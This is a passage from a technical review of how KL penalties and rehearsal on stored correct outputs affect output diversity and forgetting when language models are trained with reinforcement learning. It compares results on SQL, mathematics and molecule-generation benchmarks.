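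As σ rose and the penalty became relatively weaker, the average number of unique high-scoring molecules went from 6,569 to 6,618 and then 6,746, while the number of clearly different structures fell from 67 to 57 and then 55. So a weaker penalty yielded slightly more molecules but fewer kinds, as the theory would predict. The evidence is modest, because the counts of structures varied by 3 to 8 between random seeds and barely changed under a stricter rule for synthesis (35, 34 and 33).

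MARA found an average of 6,834 good molecules, more than REINVENT at σ = 128, but they covered 59 different structures compared with REINVENT's 67. Making good strings equally likely doesn't guarantee that they describe different kinds of molecule.

### Rehearsing what the model could already do

In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) instead train the model on its old solutions. Before training, they sample eight answers to each problem from the starting model. A problem goes into a "near-perfect" set if at least six answers are right (seven for Qwen models) and one further sample is also correct. They store correct outputs for these problems. The remaining problems form an exploration set.

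On the exploration set, the model trains with GRPO's clipped objective and no KL penalty. On the near-perfect set, it receives no reward, and the loss is only a divergence from the reference model. A weight η scales this second loss. Since the outputs and their reference probabilities are already stored, no reference model has to run during training.

They test two main divergences, both functions of u, the ratio of the policy's probability for a stored output to the reference model's:

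$$f_{\text{forward}}(u)=-\log u,\qquad f_{\text{JS}}(u)=\frac{u}{2}\log u-\frac{u+1}{2}\log\frac{u+1}{2}$$

JS (Jensen–Shannon) divergence treats the two models symmetrically. The forward KL and JS losses are both zero when u is 1. As the policy becomes less likely to produce a stored solution and u falls toward zero, the forward KL loss grows without limit, while the JS loss never exceeds 0.35.

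Their gradients differ more than these values suggest. The forward KL term pushes up the log-probability of a stored output equally strongly at every value of u, even above 1, so it amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers. The JS term has no push at u = 1 and lowers the probability when u is above 1. Its push also shrinks to zero as u approaches zero, so it is better at preventing the model from losing a solution than at recovering one it has already lost.

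Li, Zhou and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the BIRD dataset to write SQL queries, then tested it on BIRD and on Spider, a set of queries for other databases. The table gives accuracy in percent. For "One try", the model picks its most probable token at each step. GRPO here has no KL term.

| Training | BIRD, one try | BIRD, pass@16 | Spider, one try | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
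| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 |
| DAPO | 60.0 | 69.0 | 71.1 | 76.7 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty (0.01) | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 |
| Stored outputs, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
| Stored outputs, JS (η = 0.2) | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 |

On BIRD, all the trained models do better than the original with one attempt and worse with sixteen. Rehearsal reduces this drop, mostly on the unfamiliar databases. On BIRD, an ordinary KL penalty does nearly as well as rehearsal, raising pass@16 by about 4 points over GRPO without a penalty. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that reverse KL "actively accelerates this decay".

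Of the SQL-trained models tested on mathematics, the one trained with the ordinary penalty scored lowest. The original model averaged 60.4 percent on six benchmarks when it had 8 to 64 attempts at each problem. The average fell to 52.4 after GRPO, 52.6 after DAPO and 48.5 after GRPO with the ordinary penalty. With penalties that used stored outputs, it was 61.0 for forward KL and 60.2 for JS. The ordinary penalty therefore made forgetting worse in this experiment, although preserving abilities outside the training task was one of the reasons people gave for using a penalty.

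The damage from training also depends on the model. With training on mathematics instead, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average at multiple attempts rose under every method, from 65.4 percent to 67.7 with GRPO, 68.0 with either DAPO or the KL penalty, and 70.7 with JS. Llama's average fell from 55.1 percent to 51.8 with GRPO and 49.6 with the KL penalty, but only to about 54 with stored outputs. DAPO's upper clipping limit of 0.28 made training crash on Llama, so there is no DAPO result for Llama.

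More rehearsal preserves more diversity but lowers single-attempt accuracy. When every problem went into both sets, pass@16 on BIRD reached 76.6, slightly above the original model's score, but single-attempt accuracy dropped to 57.4, below plain GRPO. Putting only the 692 problems that the model had solved eight times out of eight into the near-perfect set gave a pass@16 of 73.5 and a single-attempt accuracy of 61.4. Those problems make up only 8 percent of the training data, but rehearsing them raised pass@16 almost 6 points above GRPO's.

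### Direction of the KL, or where the samples come from?

Li, Zhou and colleagues built a model that writes SQL in five styles, trained it with a reverse KL penalty, and sampled 32 answers per question. Most of the outputs had converged on one style. Forward KL kept much more of the variety. They attribute this to forward KL's tendency to cover every mode, a rule of thumb that GX-Chen and colleagues reject.

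If the styles are equally successful, the optimum under a reverse KL penalty keeps all five in their original proportions. The collapse must therefore come from the training, not from the penalty's optimum. Their "reverse KL" runs may not even have followed the gradient of reverse KL. They describe the penalty as a term added to the loss, where GRPO's usual estimator, k3, has the gradient of forward KL. If they used k3, both sides of the comparison used forward KL.

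The more important difference may be which model generated the samples. Suppose the reference model uses five styles equally often, and the policy now uses one of them only once in a thousand outputs. GRPO's KL term can restore that style only when the policy produces it. A group of 16 outputs has a 1.6 percent chance of containing it, and clipping or gradient limits may shrink the very large correction that follows. If the samples instead come from a file of the reference model's outputs, one in five uses that style, so each batch is likely to include it.

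The two methods also differ in other ways. Rehearsal applies only to problems that the model already solves, so it doesn't restrain the model on hard ones. It also uses only correct outputs, whereas a KL penalty pulls the policy toward the reference model's mistakes too. The KL penalty had a weight of 0.01 and rehearsal had a weight of up to 0.2, though stronger KL penalties held back learning, and above 0.02 the model did no better than DAPO. A fairer test of KL direction would apply the correct reverse KL gradient to the same easy problems.

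### Does the model end up solving fewer problems?

Yue and colleagues started a dispute about whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards teaches a model anything new. They found that trained models score higher with one attempt per problem, but that the base models they were trained from overtake them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version with 128 attempts.

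The same pattern appeared on the training problems. In the runs without a KL term, pass@1 rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while pass@256 fell steadily. This can't happen at the ideal optimum, with or without a penalty, because correct answers never become less likely there. The model must have lost the ability to solve some problems it could previously solve occasionally, either as a side effect of training on others or because its rare correct answers never appeared in the group of eight outputs.

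Yue and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 made these losses worse, although a penalty that held the policy close enough to the original model should reduce them. Pass@1 was about the same as without the penalty, but pass@128 was much lower. This can happen because pass@128 depends on rare successes. If the success rate on a problem falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts falls from 72 percent to 12 percent, while pass@1 hardly changes.

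The result is still strange, because a very large coefficient would freeze the model and return pass@128 to its original level. The penalty's effect would therefore have to change from harmful to helpful as the coefficient grows. Noise in GRPO's KL term might explain this, but so might ordinary variation between runs, and the comparison covers only one coefficient. The SQL experiments point the other way, at least on BIRD, where a penalty ten times as strong raised pass@16. Neither result settles how a small penalty affects pass@k.

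Keeping entropy high doesn't guarantee diversity either. Yue and colleagues raised the sampling temperature of a trained model until its entropy matched the original's. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the original model's at every k they tested. A higher temperature makes every choice more random, but it can't bring back a particular method that training has made very unlikely. In their comparison of six algorithms without a KL term, DAPO's wider clipping made little difference to pass@256. On BIRD, DAPO beat GRPO at small k, but both levelled off at about 75 percent by 256 attempts.

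A model's distance from the reference also doesn't determine how much variety it keeps. *ReCo* (2026) describes a version of GRPO that reweights outputs to counter the concentration of probability. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the model trained with ReCo finished with an entropy of 0.164, compared with 0.041 for GRPO, although the two had a similar KL from the reference model. The ReCo model also produced a wider range of reasoning approaches. Two policies can have the same total KL when one has dropped wrong answers and the other has dropped good ones, and a penalty on that total penalizes both equally.
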